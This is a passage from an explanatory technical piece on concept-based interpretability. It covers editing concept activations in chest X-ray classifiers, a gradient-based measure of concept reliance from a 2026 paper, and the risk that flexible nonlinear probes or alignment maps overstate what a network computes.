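Adding a similar term to the search for concept edits might help even without tuning the head. In the two-number network, the average natural activations with the concept present are (1, 1). Suppose the edit fixes a at 1, as before, and chooses b to minimise the squared distance from its old value plus the squared distance from this average. Then b moves from −0.5 to 0.25, and the original head's prediction rises from 0.18 to 0.68. The edit changes b because natural examples of the concept have both activations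 set.

But this would also change everything else that tends to accompany the concept. If patients with fluid are usually older, the edit would make the patient look older too. Also, 13 yes/no concepts have 8,192 possible combinations and there are only about 5,400 labelled X-rays, so many combinations would have no natural examples to average. Matching one concept at a time would be more practical.

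### Will the response hold on new inputs?

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), by Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, raises a more general concern about training a network to use concepts. The paper distinguishes two ways to make a network's output depend only on its concepts: building the network so that the head receives nothing else, as in a CBM, or adding a penalty to the training loss. A penalty encourages this property on the training data but doesn't guarantee it elsewhere, so a network may respond well to edits in training and unpredictably on new inputs.

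Their penalty is useful in its own right, because it measures what a network uses without making any edits. It compares the output's gradient, which lists how much the output changes with each activation, with the gradients of the concepts. For one output and one concept, it reduces to:

1 − cos²(angle between the two gradients)

The result is 0 if the output changes only when the concept does, and 1 if small changes along the concept's gradient have no effect on the output. In the two-number network, the probe's gradient is (1, 0). The original head's gradient points along (0, 3), which gives 1, and the tuned head's gradient points along (3, 1), which gives 0.1. For the edit-detecting head, the result is 1 on ordinary inputs and 0.2 after a full edit. So unlike intervenability, this measure can detect a head that uses the concept only after an edit.

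A tuned X-ray classifier shouldn't score 0, because its concept list is incomplete and it also needs other information. But comparing its score on unedited images before and after tuning would test the second claim directly. Barbiero and colleagues have applied the measure to Steerling-8B, a language model built around concepts. The score fell below 0.1 once they included about 500 of its roughly 33,000 supervised concepts, so the method works on large models.

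Their experiment comparing penalties with architecture is much smaller. They trained networks on four points with two inputs each and applied the penalty at only one location. After about 1,000 passes through the data, the penalised network matched the built-in version at that location, but not across the rest of the input space. A penalty at a single location is close to the weakest one could design. Fine-tuning for intervenability trains on thousands of images with a new random choice of concepts each time, and its edits worked on test images that the head had never trained on. The experiment shows that the problem is possible, but gives little idea of how often it would occur after such training.

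Images from a new hospital are a harder test than new images from the same hospital. Laguna and colleagues' two X-ray datasets make this easy to check because they have the same 13 concepts, target and labeling software. Someone could fine-tune a network on the Boston images, then test edits on the Stanford ones. If the edits helped much less there but ordinary accuracy fell only slightly, that would support Barbiero and colleagues' concern.

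They also trained small language models on children's stories, with 623 concepts, to test heads that have another source of information. Adding an unrestricted second path to a concept bottleneck made the text much more fluent but cut the average effect of a concept edit to about a third. A different design trained the concept part on its own loss and stopped the second path from influencing it. This design kept about twice as much of the effect as the unrestricted path did, and its text was the most fluent of the four concept-based designs. For a hospital willing to replace the head, it may be a better option than a loss alone.

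### Why a more flexible probe needs more caution

Nonlinear probes made edits more effective in Laguna and colleagues' experiments, but a flexible probe can calculate a concept that the network itself never calculates. For example, if a concept is present exactly when two values a and b have opposite signs, no linear probe can detect it, but a small nonlinear one can. The nonlinear probe's success would show that the activations contain a and b, but not that any later layer combines them.

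A related problem affects methods that search for a causal model inside a network. Grant and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map can align any causal model with a neural network. If so, success on every swap made through an unrestricted map would be very weak evidence that the network works as the causal model describes.

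This can happen even with a linear map. Suppose we describe the two-number network's activations by a and the difference b − a, instead of by a and b. An input with the concept absent has activations (−1, −1), which become (−1, 0). An input with the concept present has (1, 1), which becomes (1, 0). If we replace the first number of the concept-absent input with that of the concept-present input, we get (1, 0), which converts back to (1, 1). The original head uses only b, but it returns 0.95 because converting back changed b along with a. This makes it look as if the head uses a. It can't happen if the map may only rotate the activations and a is one of its axes. A flexible nonlinear map can change other activations in much more complicated ways.

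The result concerns maps that researchers adjust until the swaps give the right outputs. Laguna and colleagues' probe, by contrast, trains only on concept labels and never on the head's predictions. But fine-tuning adjusts the head until it gives the right answers to whatever edits the probe produces, and a nonlinear probe adds more freedom in choosing those edits. This flexibility makes the test with meaningless concepts especially important, and the test should use the same kind of probe and the same amount of tuning as the real system.
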